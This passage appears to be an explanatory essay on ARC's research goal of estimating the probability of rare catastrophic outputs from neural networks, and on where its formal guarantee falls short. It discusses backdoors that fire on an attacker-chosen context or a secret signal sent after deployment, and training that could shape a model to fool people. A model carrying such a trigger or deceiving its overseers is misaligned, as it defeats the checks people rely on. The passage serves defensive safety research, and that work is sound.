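The formal goal is to match sampling, which means that an estimator given a short explanation of a network's structure, and enough time to run the network 1/ε² times, should have a mean squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the output. Here ε measures precision, not the attacker's allowance. This guarantee is weak for very rare events. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸ and the estimator has time for a million runs, the permitted root-mean-square error is about 10⁻¹², a million times the probability itself. ARC expects a method that matches sampling on every network to do much better on trained networks, because they have more structure that the method can use.

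If the estimator had to estimate only one quantity for a network, the explanation could simply contain it. In the precise statement, ARC therefore splits each input into a context and a remainder, and asks for the average output over all remainders, given the context. The estimate has to be accurate only on average over randomly drawn contexts. ARC says that accuracy on every context would be "too much to ask for," because a context could describe any program, and the estimator would have to predict that program's behavior without an explanation of it.

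The network's weights may be as bad as possible, like f in the backdoor game, but the context is random, like the trigger x*. An estimator can therefore meet the standard and still be badly wrong on a rare context that an attacker chose.

The inputs cause a similar problem. ARC's training plan includes a search for dangerous inputs, and ARC wants this search to cover inputs that nobody can produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a number that nobody has publicly factored. The formal statement replaces the search with uniformly random bits. An attacker who knows how real use will differ from those bits, or who plans to send a secret signal once the model is in use, can exploit the difference. ARC notes that a generative model can turn random bits into realistic inputs, and that the estimator can treat this generator as part of the network. But a generator built from today's data would still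 produce few convincing inputs from 2032.

According to the later post, ARC is willing to learn about the distribution of inputs by sampling because nothing has shaped the outside world to fool people, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so. This is reasonable for a model that reacts to the date, but less so when the inputs come from someone trying to set off a backdoor, such as an applicant who has bought the right digits.

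*Competing with sampling* also states a version of the goal in which an "explaining" algorithm runs alongside the training algorithm, uses a similar amount of computing time, and records structure as it forms. Even if this doubled the cost of training, ARC would consider it well worth it to avoid catastrophe. Accuracy in this version is averaged over the random choices made in training as well as over contexts.

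ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for networks with random weights, which contain no learned mechanism to find. For trained networks, it reports partial progress in the narrow case of two-layer networks where only the second layer is trained. ARC writes in the later post that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and passing it to an estimator, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag."
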